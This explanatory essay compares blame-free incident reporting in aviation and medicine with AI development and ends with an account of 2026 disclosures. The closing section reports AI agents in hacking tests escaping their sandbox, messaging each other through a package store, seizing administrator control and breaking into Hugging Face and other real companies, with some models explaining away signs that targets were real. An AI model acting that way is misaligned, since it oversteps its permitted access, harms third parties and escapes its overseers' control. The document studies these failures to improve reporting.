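# Blame-free reporting of AI failures, and whether AI development should be open

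## What blame-free reporting and open development mean

Blame-free reporting lets people report honest mistakes without being punished. It is also called non-punitive or non-judgemental reporting. The best-known example is in aviation, where pilots report their own errors to a system at NASA, and hospitals have built similar schemes. In recent years researchers have proposed the same for artificial intelligence (AI). This proposal often comes with another, that AI developers should work in the open by publishing their research and releasing their models, on the theory that mistakes are then discovered sooner. A company can adopt either without the other, though people tend to treat them as one proposal.

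Blame-free reporting and open development both address a problem of incentives. When an AI system fails, its developer learns something that would also help others building similar systems, but disclosing the failure brings the developer bad headlines. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) points out that the organisation that shares an incident bears the harm of doing so, while everyone who learns from the account benefits.

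Suppose that *n* other developers are about to make the same mistake, that a candid account would spare each of them a loss of *b*, and that publishing it would lose the company *c* through reputational damage and legal risk. Publication benefits the industry as a whole whenever *nb* is larger than *c*. But the company itself gains almost nothing from publishing, because it already knows the lesson, so it keeps quiet even when *nb* is many times *c*. If every developer has a failure to report and reasons this way, each avoids losing *c* but forgoes *nb*, and all of them end up worse off than if all had reported. This calculation is simplified, since a company that reports regularly may earn some trust, as Brundage and colleagues note. Still, they expect organisations by default to publicise mainly their successes, which leaves regulators and users with too optimistic a view.

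Support for reporting has done little to change this. In a 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, 76 per cent of 51 respondents strongly agreed that developers of advanced AI should report accidents and near misses to government bodies and to each other, and another 20 per cent somewhat agreed. Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues, who quote that survey in a collection of sources on incident reporting, knew of no reporting policy at any major AI company, though one of them had heard that some companies tracked incidents internally.

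Recording a failure may create legal risk for a company well before it publishes anything. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that a plaintiff who sues over a product has to establish a harm, and that a court can order a company to hand over its own record of harms. He points to a March 2026 verdict that found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand similar suits pending. He says companies gather user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes as a record of harms, and avoid the words "harm" and "incident". If he is right, companies have a reason not to write down what they learn from a failure, and even their own engineers may then lose that knowledge.

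Employees, like companies, have something to lose when a failure is reported. An engineer who noticed or caused the failure may fear losing a job or a promotion, and a company can hardly report what its staff have hidden from it. A reporting system therefore has to deal with both employees' and companies' fears, and each requires different tools.

### Incidents, near misses and kinds of report

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit set for it. Laws and official frameworks usually define the word more narrowly. Brundage and colleagues define it more broadly, as undesired or unexpected behaviour that "causes or could cause harm". Their definition includes what most safety fields call a near miss, an event that could have become an incident but did not.

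CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* recounts a pilot's near miss. He was flying himself around California when another radio call drowned out the part of a controller's message that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". The controller had told him to stay out of a block of controlled airspace, but he believed he had permission to enter and briefly clipped its corner. Nothing dramatic followed, but he reported the incident to NASA's system. Without that report, there might be no record of a communication fault that could have misled any pilot on the frequency.

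The recipient of a confidential report knows who sent it but does not reveal the name, while an anonymous report hides the sender from the recipient as well. Anonymity seems safer for the sender, but it prevents the recipient from asking follow-up questions, and for a complicated technical failure the answers may be more useful than the first account. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, list the anonymity of reporters among seven choices that shape any such reporting system.

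De-identification comes later, when the recipient removes details that would show which person or company a report is about and can then pass the lesson on. Brundage and colleagues treat this separately from how widely the report is shared. The public may learn of an incident without learning which person or company was involved, and a closed group may learn both.

A safe harbour is a promise, in law or in a contract, that someone who reports under stated conditions will not face stated penalties. A regulator's promise not to impose fines does not stop a private plaintiff from suing, and an employer's promise binds neither regulators nor plaintiffs.

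### Just culture

"Blame-free" slightly overstates what most such systems offer. Few people would want an employer to excuse everything, and the usual compromise is called just culture, a workplace rule that excuses honest error, corrects risky habits and punishes only recklessness or intent. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who brought the idea from aviation into American hospitals, sorts conduct into three classes in PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), an interview for a patient-safety website.

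Honest error is inadvertent, as when a driver looks down at the speedometer and finds that the car has crept over the limit. A risky habit, which Marx calls at-risk behaviour, is a shortcut that a person has come to think harmless, as when a nurse stops checking two forms of identification because she knows who her patient is. Recklessness is a choice to put others in danger, and Marx's example is drunk driving.

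ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior*, a guide for hospitals, recommends a different response to each class. Managers should console a person who made an honest error and redesign the system that let it happen. They should coach a person with a risky habit and remove whatever rewards the habit, since colleagues often admire the speed of a nurse who skips checks. They should discipline only people who are reckless. The guide counts a person as reckless only if they knew the risk, so someone who knowingly breaks a rule but sincerely believes it is safe to do so has a risky habit. According to ECRI, many hospitals wrongly treat every knowing violation as misconduct.

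Marx would treat a reckless act the same way whether or not it harmed anyone, because he thinks the outcome should make no difference. He describes the opposite attitude in hospitals as "no harm, no foul". This is probably the most useful part of the idea for reporting. A manager who judges by outcomes will ignore a near miss, then harshly punish the next person who makes the same mistake and causes harm. Staff who have seen this happen have good reason not to report either kind of mistake.

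It is less certain that anyone can apply the classes fairly. Marx himself admits that the boundary between habit and recklessness moves. He puts doctors' compliance with hand-washing standards on their rounds at close to 50 per cent. An outsider might call that reckless, but it counted as a habit because the hospitals had come to tolerate it. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, goes further in *Just Culture* and objects that sorting other people's behaviour by what they supposedly intended is "only apparently simple". He has a point, especially in a young field. ECRI's guide takes it as one sign of recklessness that the person knows colleagues do not behave that way, but much of AI development has few settled habits to compare with.

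Dekker's answer is to worry less about the categories and more about who applies them. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, recommends this approach to organisations that build or use AI. He advises them to keep the handling of failures separate from performance reviews, allow appeals, put people who know the work on the panel, and give staff a say in who sits on it. Dobbe builds on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's maxim, "Blame is the enemy of safety". He also lists reasons people don't use reporting systems that removing blame would not fix, including a confusing form and the sense that nobody follows up.

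Just culture is a workplace rule. It can protect an engineer from being punished by her manager for a slip, but it does not bind courts, regulators or newspapers. Marx saw the same limit in medicine, where a harmed patient could still sue regardless of the hospital's policy on blame. Proposals for AI therefore usually pair just culture with some form of safe harbour for the company.

### Three things that people call "open"

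A developer can be open about its failures, its research or its models. Openness about failures means telling outsiders what went wrong. Its fullest form is a post-mortem, a written account of what failed, why, and what the developer will change. Openness about research means publishing papers and code that explain how systems work or how to build them. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and run the trained parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, though its training data and code may still be secret. In closed development, the weights, methods and internal test results all stay inside the company.

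None of these guarantees another. Microsoft's chatbot Tay was a closed product that the public could not download. Microsoft withdrew it from Twitter in 2016, within a day of its launch, after users got it to post abuse. Yet the company published a retrospective on the failure, which Brundage and colleagues cite as an example of a developer analysing an incident in public.

Conversely, a developer could post a model's weights for anyone to download but keep its test results private. Suppose that in tests before release, the model sometimes deleted files it had no instruction to touch. The developer retrained it, the behaviour became rare, and the results stayed in an internal folder. Users have the complete model but don't know what to look for. Some may find the fault themselves, and that possibility is a large part of the case for open models, but they would be rediscovering something the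 developer already knew. The weights also don't contain any record of faults in the developer's procedures, such as a test that somebody skipped to meet a deadline.

The claim that open development makes it faster to learn from mistakes is therefore at least two claims, one about released models and one about published research. Neither follows from the case for reporting failures. Brundage and colleagues likewise treat incident sharing as related to, but separate from, the question of what research to publish.

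### What the public could learn before 2026

Until several developers published accounts of serious incidents in 2026, most public knowledge of AI failures came from press reports collected in databases. McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018, first with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition. His founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), describes an index of more than 1,000 reports from the popular, trade and academic press. All reports on the same event share an incident number. Incident 3, the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, had 18 reports.

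The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, followed with an automated monitor whose first phase began in 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Incidents* page. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news platform processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, and that language models then classify each group as an incident, a hazard or neither. A hazard here is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident.

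| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Main source | News articles that volunteers submit | News articles from an automated feed |
| Who decides what goes in | Human editors | Language models |
| Covers events without harm? | Yes, "near harm" events | Yes, as hazards |
| Size in 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |

The counts, which come from *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), are a poor measure of how often AI fails. The OECD's software groups articles within a rolling window of four days, so it can count a story that returns to the news a month later as a new event. In the other database, 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, mostly by sending in articles they happened to read. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) add in *From Incidents to Insights* that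 contributors submit only a very small fraction of the incidents that the media report, and that almost all of these submissions come from English-language coverage.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between an AI failure and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, and make a record that survives. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. The losses compound, so if half of the remaining events passed each filter, fewer than two in a hundred would be entered.

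Near misses are likely to drop out at almost every stage, although neither database's definition excludes them, as the table shows. The OECD's thousands of hazards show that journalists do write about dangers before they cause harm, but those are dangers that outsiders could see. When an engineer stops a faulty system in time, there is no victim and no lawsuit, and the only trace may be a line in a log that the company owns. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, found that every one had reached the record through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform. Journalists, litigants and regulators seldom learn of near misses.

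A search by Mengesha and colleagues suggests how much a developer's own figures can add. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. For 2025 they found twelve matching entries, which together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six entries concerned individuals and three were safety tests, so nearly all the cases must come from the other three, one of which is based on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

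In *How to Deal with an AI Near-Miss* (2023), Kris Shrishak, a technology-policy researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, pointed out that cataloguing press reports does not prevent incidents, and proposed that AI copy aviation by keeping a database of near misses. The database would have four properties, which Stein-Perlman and colleagues quote at length. Reporting would be voluntary, because it takes effort and supplements the compulsory reporting of serious incidents. It would be confidential, with no identifying details published, so that reporters could say frankly whether a person had made a mistake. Reporters would receive limited immunity from fines, and proof of submission to show the regulator if a serious incident came later. The reporting form would be short. Shrishak wanted a trusted third party, not the regulator, to keep the database, because the keeper would see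 reporters' names when issuing the proof.

The plan works almost entirely by lowering *c* in the sum at the start of this section. Confidentiality reduces the harm to reputation, immunity lowers the expected fines, and a short form saves time. But the company itself still gains little from reporting, so a voluntary scheme depends on *c* falling very low. Immunity from fines also does not solve McGregor's problem, because there companies fear plaintiffs, and a near-miss report that a court can obtain would help plaintiffs show that the company knew of the danger.

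## How protected reporting works in aviation and medicine

The system Shrishak wanted AI to copy is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the US space agency NASA has run since April 1976. A near miss led to its creation. NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026), the system's newsletter, recounts that in the autumn of 1974 an airline crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountaintop. The airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake in the same place and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board.

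The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying, started a reporting scheme on 30 April 1975. On an early report form, the FAA promised to take no disciplinary action over a covered incident reported within five days. Even so, it agreed that August to let NASA receive and analyse the reports. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, quotes the FAA's reason: its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program".

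Under the first scheme, pilots had to report their mistakes to the FAA, which could suspend their licences. That scheme lasted less than a year, so nobody can say whether pilots would have come to trust it. NASA, which ran the second scheme, had no power to suspend licences and employed researchers who studied human error. The FAA still funded NASA's scheme and decided penalties. Pilots did use the new scheme, which received 1,464 reports in its first quarter of operation (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*).

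### One report's path

FAA's circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current terms for reporting to NASA. A pilot like the one who briefly entered controlled airspace in California can file a report, as can controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers, drone operators and anyone else who sees a danger. The form takes about half an hour. To be protected from penalties, the pilot must send it within ten days of the violation, or of the day when he noticed it or should have noticed it.

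The top of the report form for NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is an identification strip with the reporter's name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen every report within five working days. ASRS analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and one of them may telephone the reporter to clear up a point. After the analysis, NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy. Analysts also delete anything in the text that could identify the reporter or others, and NASA then destroys the original report.

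From then on, not even NASA can tell who wrote the report, and the pilot holds the only proof that he did. Because the report is confidential at first and becomes anonymous only later, analysts can question the sender, but little remains for a court to demand afterward. The FAA states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality since NASA took it over.

The pilot gets two kinds of protection. First, a federal regulation forbids the FAA to use his report, or anything derived from it, to take action against him. The second applies if the FAA opens a case without the report, for example because a controller saw his aircraft on radar and told the agency. The FAA may still find that he broke a rule, and that finding stands, but it will not fine him or suspend his licence if the mistake was inadvertent, he had no violation on the FAA's books in the past five years, and he can show that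 he reported in time. This waiver is FAA policy, and the circular does not have the force of law.

Some cases are not protected. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. It leaves the reporter's name on both. The waiver also excludes violations that reveal a lack of competence. These exclusions may do the system fairly little harm. Only around 10 per cent of the actions that contribute to bad events are culpable, according to the psychologist James Reason's foreword to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by the Global Aviation Information Network, an industry and government group.

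The requirement that a violation be "inadvertent" is harder to apply. As the terms suggest, a federal appeals court upheld the suspension of a pilot who had filed a report, because his violation was deliberate. But Shackelford's *Proving inadvertence to support an ASRP waiver of sanction*, a law firm article, describes a pilot who lost the waiver because the Safety Board considered his conduct neither deliberate nor inadvertent. A pilot with a doubtful case therefore can't be sure, when he files a report, that it will spare him any penalty.

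A pilot who has broken a rule must decide whether to report it. Let *S* be the penalty, *p* the chance that the regulator learns of the violation from someone else, and *q* the chance that filing a report exposes him to a penalty he would otherwise have escaped. If he stays silent, his expected penalty is *pS*. If he files and the waiver holds, it is *qS*, and he spends half an hour on the form. He is better off filing when reducing his expected penalty by (*p* − *q*)*S* is worth more to him than the half-hour. The FAA's first scheme offered leniency, but pilots had to guess *q*. Sending the reports to NASA instead reduced *q* towards zero.

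The waiver gives a pilot no reason to report a mistake that nobody else could have noticed, because *p* is then close to zero as well. Reports of such mistakes depend on goodwill, and probably on whether pilots see their reports lead to changes.

### How the lessons get back to pilots

When a report describes a hazard that somebody could remove, NASA sends an alert, without names, to whoever has the authority to act. It sent 36 alerts in February 2026, 13 of them about airports. Over fifty years it has sent more than 8,150 alerts from over 2.3 million reports, or roughly one for every 280 reports.

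NASA cannot order anyone to fix anything. Of the 130 bulletins that Billings and colleagues counted in the first quarter, 108 drew a response, and 70 of those led to action. A recent alert concerned taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the area met the standards, but that it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it nearer the runway edge so that nobody would mistake the area for one in use. Another alert led the FAA to find that a published chart and the controllers' chart showed the same holding pattern differently.

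Most reports never lead to an alert. Analysts code a selection for a public database, and the newsletter prints extracts on a theme such as icing or time pressure, so a pilot who has never flown into Dulles can still learn what went wrong there. Users have searched the database more than 420,000 times since 2006, and NASA says the newsletter gets over 1.5 million reads a year.

The system is cheap for its size. NASA received 8,846 reports in February 2026, a little over half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, and says it now generally gets more than 10,000 a month. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing to renew its permission to collect the reports, gives the cost of processing as about $3 million a year. With 126,000 aviation reports expected, that comes to about $24 each. According to the same filing, airlines forward about 107,000 of those reports, or 85 per cent, from their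 internal systems, so most do not come from pilots writing to NASA on their own.

### The Aviation Safety Action Program

One such internal system is the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which began at American Airlines in 1994. The airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union sign an agreement, and a committee with one member from each party reviews every report. The committee accepts a report unless the employee deliberately broke a rule or disregarded safety, committed a crime, misused drugs or alcohol, or lied. If the committee accepts the report, the FAA does not act against the employee's licence, though the committee may contact the employee or send them for more training.

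The regulator sits on the committee that reviews reports, which the FAA thought in 1975 would frighten pilots away. A signed agreement, rather than distance from the regulator, protects employees, and their union also has a seat on the committee. The airline benefits too, because the committee knows which crew, aircraft and procedures were involved and can correct problems with all three. NASA cannot have a reporter retrained, because it returns the identifying strip and no longer knows who filed the report.

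By March 2025 the FAA listed 262 operators with 767 programmes among them. The FAA's *Expansion of Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP)* (2026), a January notice, gives instructions for extending the programme to corporations' own safety systems. People sometimes report the same event separately, which gives investigators more than one view of it. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* records 2,079 reports about 1,458 events.

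Both systems protect individuals. NASA describes ASRS reports as coming from people, not businesses. A company that finds it has broken the rules uses a separate channel, described in FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024). An "ASRS for AI" that relied on companies to file the reports would therefore be doing something ASRS does not do.

### Denmark's two changes of rule

Denmark changed the protection of its aviation reports twice within a few years, and the number of reports changed both times. According to Henning Christensen, a director at the Danish aviation authority, in *Learning from Incidents* (2007), the first change came in 1997, when freedom-of-information law forced the authority to reveal what was in its reports. Operators reproached the authority, accident investigators stopped giving it extra information, and in 1998 it received half as many reports as in 1996.

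The second change was deliberate. Air traffic controllers who let two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow had been keeping quiet for fear of punishment, and in 2000 the chairman of their association explained this on prime-time television. Parliament then passed a law, in force from August 2001, that required pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports to report or be fined. The law made it illegal for the authority to disclose a report. It also barred prosecution or discipline based on a report filed within 72 hours, unless the event involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse.

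SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), an article in an aviation safety encyclopaedia, describes how protected reporting works at Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control. Reports go into a locked compartment that only the safety investigators can open. The investigators give management a controller's name only for gross negligence, substance abuse or signs that the controller is no longer competent. Managers may then retrain the controller or take him off some duties. They may never do this as a punishment, though a controller who loses his position may still feel punished.

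The duty to report also strengthens the protection. When an aircraft strays because of a controller's slip, the pilot has to report it, and the controller keeps his immunity only if he reports it too. In the sum above, each person's duty to report raises *p* for the other.

Naviair's controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the law and 980 in the first year after it, according to the Global Aviation Information Network. This 65-fold increase is a poor measure of the law's effect on willingness to report, because many of the 980 reports were of kinds that nobody had filed before. Reports of losses of separation, in which aircraft came too close to each other, roughly tripled from 15 to between 40 and 50, which is still a large increase. Pilots' reports rose by less. Denmark reported an increase of more than 75 per cent in *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive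 Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency.

Even that may overstate the law's effect somewhat. If pilots' reports had also halved after 1997 and had not recovered by 2001, a gain of 75 per cent would have brought them back to about seven-eighths of their 1996 level. But the new level lasted. Christensen counted 20,722 reports of all kinds by March 2007, an average of about 3,700 a year.

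The rise cannot be attributed to immunity alone, because the duty to report and the ban on disclosure took effect on the same day. Naviair also set up a department of six investigators and recording specialists, briefed its controllers at length and let them file electronically. The earlier fall is clearer evidence, since the main change in 1997 was whether outsiders could read the reports. Dekker and Laursen found that elsewhere, too, reporting fell sharply or stopped when courts or others threatened to expose people who had reported in confidence. They also state that reports increased hugely in every system that moved to confidentiality, but they rely partly on Naviair's own account, so this does not independently confirm the Danish figures.

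New Zealand tried to encourage reporting without changing its law. From about 2000, its regulator followed a policy of acting only against recklessness, but the law still made carelessness an offence. The regulator believed many people still hesitated to report because of the law, and it wanted parliament to amend it.

### What a count of reports leaves out

NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39 per cent. The number fell because the pandemic reduced flights, and with them the occasions for mistakes, not because pilots had become more careful or more secretive. To turn the number of reports into a rate of reporting, one would need to know how many mistakes people made, reported or not, and nobody knows that. Airlines also forward reports to NASA, so a new data link can raise the total even if no pilot has become more willing to report.

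People who run these systems tend to interpret report counts favorably. When reports surged in 2023, NASA called this a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture" (AVweb, *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*). When charter operators' reports fell in 2025, the Air Charter Safety Foundation saw encouraging signs that its members had fixed problems, though it promised to watch for "Reporting Fatigue". Both interpretations may be right, but if a rise and a fall are both treated as good news, the total alone cannot show whether the system works.

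A count of reports sets a minimum for how many times a problem occurred, and that minimum is often enough to justify looking into it. Between 1988 and 1994, pilots and others reported to NASA 34,404 flights that overshot their assigned altitude, so at least that many did.

In one Danish case, reports led to a remedy and possibly to fewer incidents. Early analysis found many events in which an aircraft had entered a runway without permission or nearly done so. The authority ran a campaign in autumn 2002 for operators, flying clubs and training schools, and traced the problem mainly to leisure flying at a single airport with a complicated layout. According to Christensen's figures, recorded cases in private aviation fell from 52 in 2003 to 9 in 2006. These figures count reports, so the fall could mean that pilots had stopped reporting. That is less likely because the total across all kinds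 of event stayed steady, but the case covers only one airport and one kind of mistake.

It is harder to tell how much reporting has improved the safety of flying as a whole. NASA credits its reports with contributing to the 1981 rule against idle talk in the cockpit at critical moments, the training of crews to work as a team, and the system that warns pilots of other aircraft nearby. Each of these also had other causes. Engines, navigation and simulators improved over the same decades, and no comparable country made the same changes without a reporting system. NASA concedes that the number of accidents its program has prevented is unknowable. There is fairly good evidence that protection brings in reports and that some reports lead to fixes, but there is no figure for the lives saved.

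### Hospitals, where somebody else can count

Medical researchers can partly make up for the missing denominator, because a patient's chart may show an error that no one reported. Amy Edmondson, who studies how organisations behave, used chart data in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). Medical researchers had spent six months collecting data on medication errors in eight units of two hospitals, partly from charts and partly from what staff told them. Edmondson surveyed the staff about their teams and nurse managers, and found that the better-run units had more errors, although she had expected them to have fewer.

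She suspected that the better-run units were admitting more errors rather than making more. A second researcher, who knew neither the error counts nor the survey results, then observed the units and interviewed staff. Staff in units with high counts tended to describe mistakes as normal and worth discussing, while those in units with low counts spoke of blame and keeping quiet. The explanation is persuasive, but the study covered only eight units, and the charts could not provide a complete count of actual errors.

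Later studies have had mixed results. *Relationships between nurse managers’ work activities, nurses’ job satisfaction, patient satisfaction* found more medication errors in units where managers spent more time on planning and evaluation. It also found 10 to 15 times as many errors in two of its hospitals as in a third, and differences in what staff record probably explain part of that gap. But in *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals*, a review of earlier research, four of the six studies on the subject linked positive attitudes to safety with fewer medication errors. One of the four used hospitals' own incident records, so it conflicts directly with Edmondson's result.

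Both results can be true. The number of recorded errors is the number of errors made multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose a badly run unit makes 100 errors and reports 10 per cent of them, while a well-run unit makes 50 and reports 60 per cent. The well-run unit records 30 errors and the badly run unit records 10, though the well-run unit made half as many. If the badly run unit had reported half its errors, it would have recorded 50, more than the well-run unit. Good leadership probably lowers the number of errors and raises the share reported, so the recorded figure rises or falls depending on which effect is larger.

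That share appears to be low in many hospitals. *Prevalence of medication errors and its related factors in Iranian nurses*, which pools earlier studies, found that 54 per cent of nurses had made a medication error and that only 39 per cent reported theirs. An earlier review put the reporting figure at 36 per cent. *Knowledge and Attitudes Regarding Medication Errors among Nurses*, a study of major hospitals in Jeddah, found that the prevalence of errors was 72.1 per cent and that staff had reported fewer than half of them. Such studies usually ask nurses about their own conduct, and a nurse who hides an error from her hospital may also hide it from a researcher, so the true reporting rates could be lower.

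### The Patient Safety Act

Hospitals have their own reason not to collect reports, since a patient's lawyer may ask for them. The US Congress addressed this in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can gather accounts of errors and near misses and send them to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that the federal health department lists for the purpose. The organisation compares reports from many hospitals and advises them. The Act makes this material privileged, so with narrow exceptions a court can neither order the hospital to hand it over nor admit it as evidence. One exception allows a judge to release material for a criminal trial after examining it in private. The Act also forbids hospitals to punish employees for reporting in good faith.

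The privilege covers the report but not the underlying facts. An injured patient can still sue and prove the case from the medical record and from documents the hospital keeps for other purposes, none of which are privileged. By protecting the report, the Act addresses much the same worry about lawsuits that McGregor describes in AI companies. Aviation addresses it by destroying the link between a report and its author, whereas a hospital can keep its full analysis, including names, and rely on the law to keep it out of court.

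That reliance has risks, because states also require hospitals to record certain serious events, and the same document may serve both purposes. Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see records of adverse incidents, and in 2017 the state's Supreme Court held that the federal privilege did not cover reports that state law required a hospital to make. A Florida hospital could therefore have to give such reports to a patient who was suing it, even if it had placed them in its protected system.

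## What AI developers disclosed in 2026, and what followed

AI developers had nothing like NASA's reporting system in July 2026, when OpenAI discovered that its models had broken into another company. Over the next four months, OpenAI and others described a series of similar failures, often in posts on their own websites, where they chose what to include. Nearly all the failures involved AI agents, language models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Most happened during testing or training, not while customers were using the models.

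### How the Hugging Face breach came to light

Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers, announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had reported the attack to law enforcement and did not know who was responsible. OpenAI said five days later that its models were behind the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

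OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack in an environment it had meant to seal off from the internet. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents escaped the environment, looked online for the answers, and broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that the answers might be there.

In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI traces the failure back to 26 May, when an internal team noticed an agent using a shared store of software packages as a message board and saw that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test and to the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents' activity crashed the store on 4 July, and the next day responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store,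 blocked the routes it knew about, and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

OpenAI still did not know of its own involvement when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July. It had read Hugging Face's announcement and got in touch as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, another alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate, and they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left behind. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

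Given what staff knew at the time, the discoveries of 27 June and 5 July were near misses. OpenAI's warning did not spread even as far as the one before the crash of TWA Flight 514. The leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that agents had been messaging one another, and OpenAI says such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Nothing in its account suggests that anyone kept quiet for fear of blame, though a company would be unlikely to publish that. By OpenAI's account, people raised the alarm and others judged that it could wait, and a promise not to punish anyone would not have changed that judgement.

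No outsider has published a check on the account of the three early warnings, all of which came before 7 July. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, released a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report. OpenAI had commissioned the analysis and limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains.

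Even so, OpenAI published facts that embarrassed it, including those behind the headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 20 July, OpenAI had also published an account of a different model misbehaving during internal use, though no victim was pressing for an explanation. The engineering blog post *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents* calls both July reports "unusually candid".

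### Anthropic's search of its own records

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests and stopped all such tests. By the next day, it had found three incidents. A week after the search began, it published them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

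The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that provides such tests, had left the connection open. In one test, the imaginary target shared its name with a real company, and the model took data from that company. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, a model that could not reach its imaginary target broke into a real company's application and stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

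Anthropic says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search, and repeated this a month later in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The dates support this, because the earliest of the three incidents went back to April and the evidence had been in the records for about three months. Neither of the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. Without OpenAI's announcement, the incidents would probably have stayed hidden for longer.

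It remains unclear whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular noticed odd activity before 23 July. Members of Congress asked Anthropic about this on 10 August. They complained in a follow-up letter, published by Rep. Casar's office, that Anthropic's response did not address the question. If someone had noticed, OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to act on a warning it already had.

Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July had not prompted the same search. Anthropic began searching only after OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI at first read Hugging Face's announcement thinking it might be a victim too. Hugging Face could describe the attack but not where it came from. Other developers checked their own records because OpenAI revealed that the attacker had been a model under test. Hugging Face's disclosure still mattered, because OpenAI matched its own findings against it on 20 July.

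Anthropic wrote that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with "a blameless postmortem culture". This concerns how a company treats its contractor, so readers can't tell from it whether an Anthropic employee who had left a connection open could have admitted it safely.

Anthropic's explanation changed during its investigation. In July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that surrounds a model. By 31 August it also blamed two faults in the models, which had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had been willing to do harm to finish a task. In September Anthropic said these faults were more serious than the forms it had reported before, and that METR would review the incidents for an initial eight weeks. A developer that acted on the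 July post alone might have fixed its network settings without changing its models.

In August, Anthropic staff found a fourth incident, from January, while collecting material for METR's outside review, which was not yet finished. The incident was in a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic had used AI agents to search the records in July, and the agents missed these transcripts (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* quotes Anthropic's explanation).

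The contractor Irregular's mistake of leaving connections open also affected tests of models from OpenAI and Meta, bringing the number of affected developers to three. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reported that Irregular's post-mortem of 14 August did not include the total number of real attacks. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused Irregular of "marketing spin" and of wording that made several break-ins sound like one. Anthropic's post had included counts, dates and the models involved, which made Irregular's omissions easier to see.

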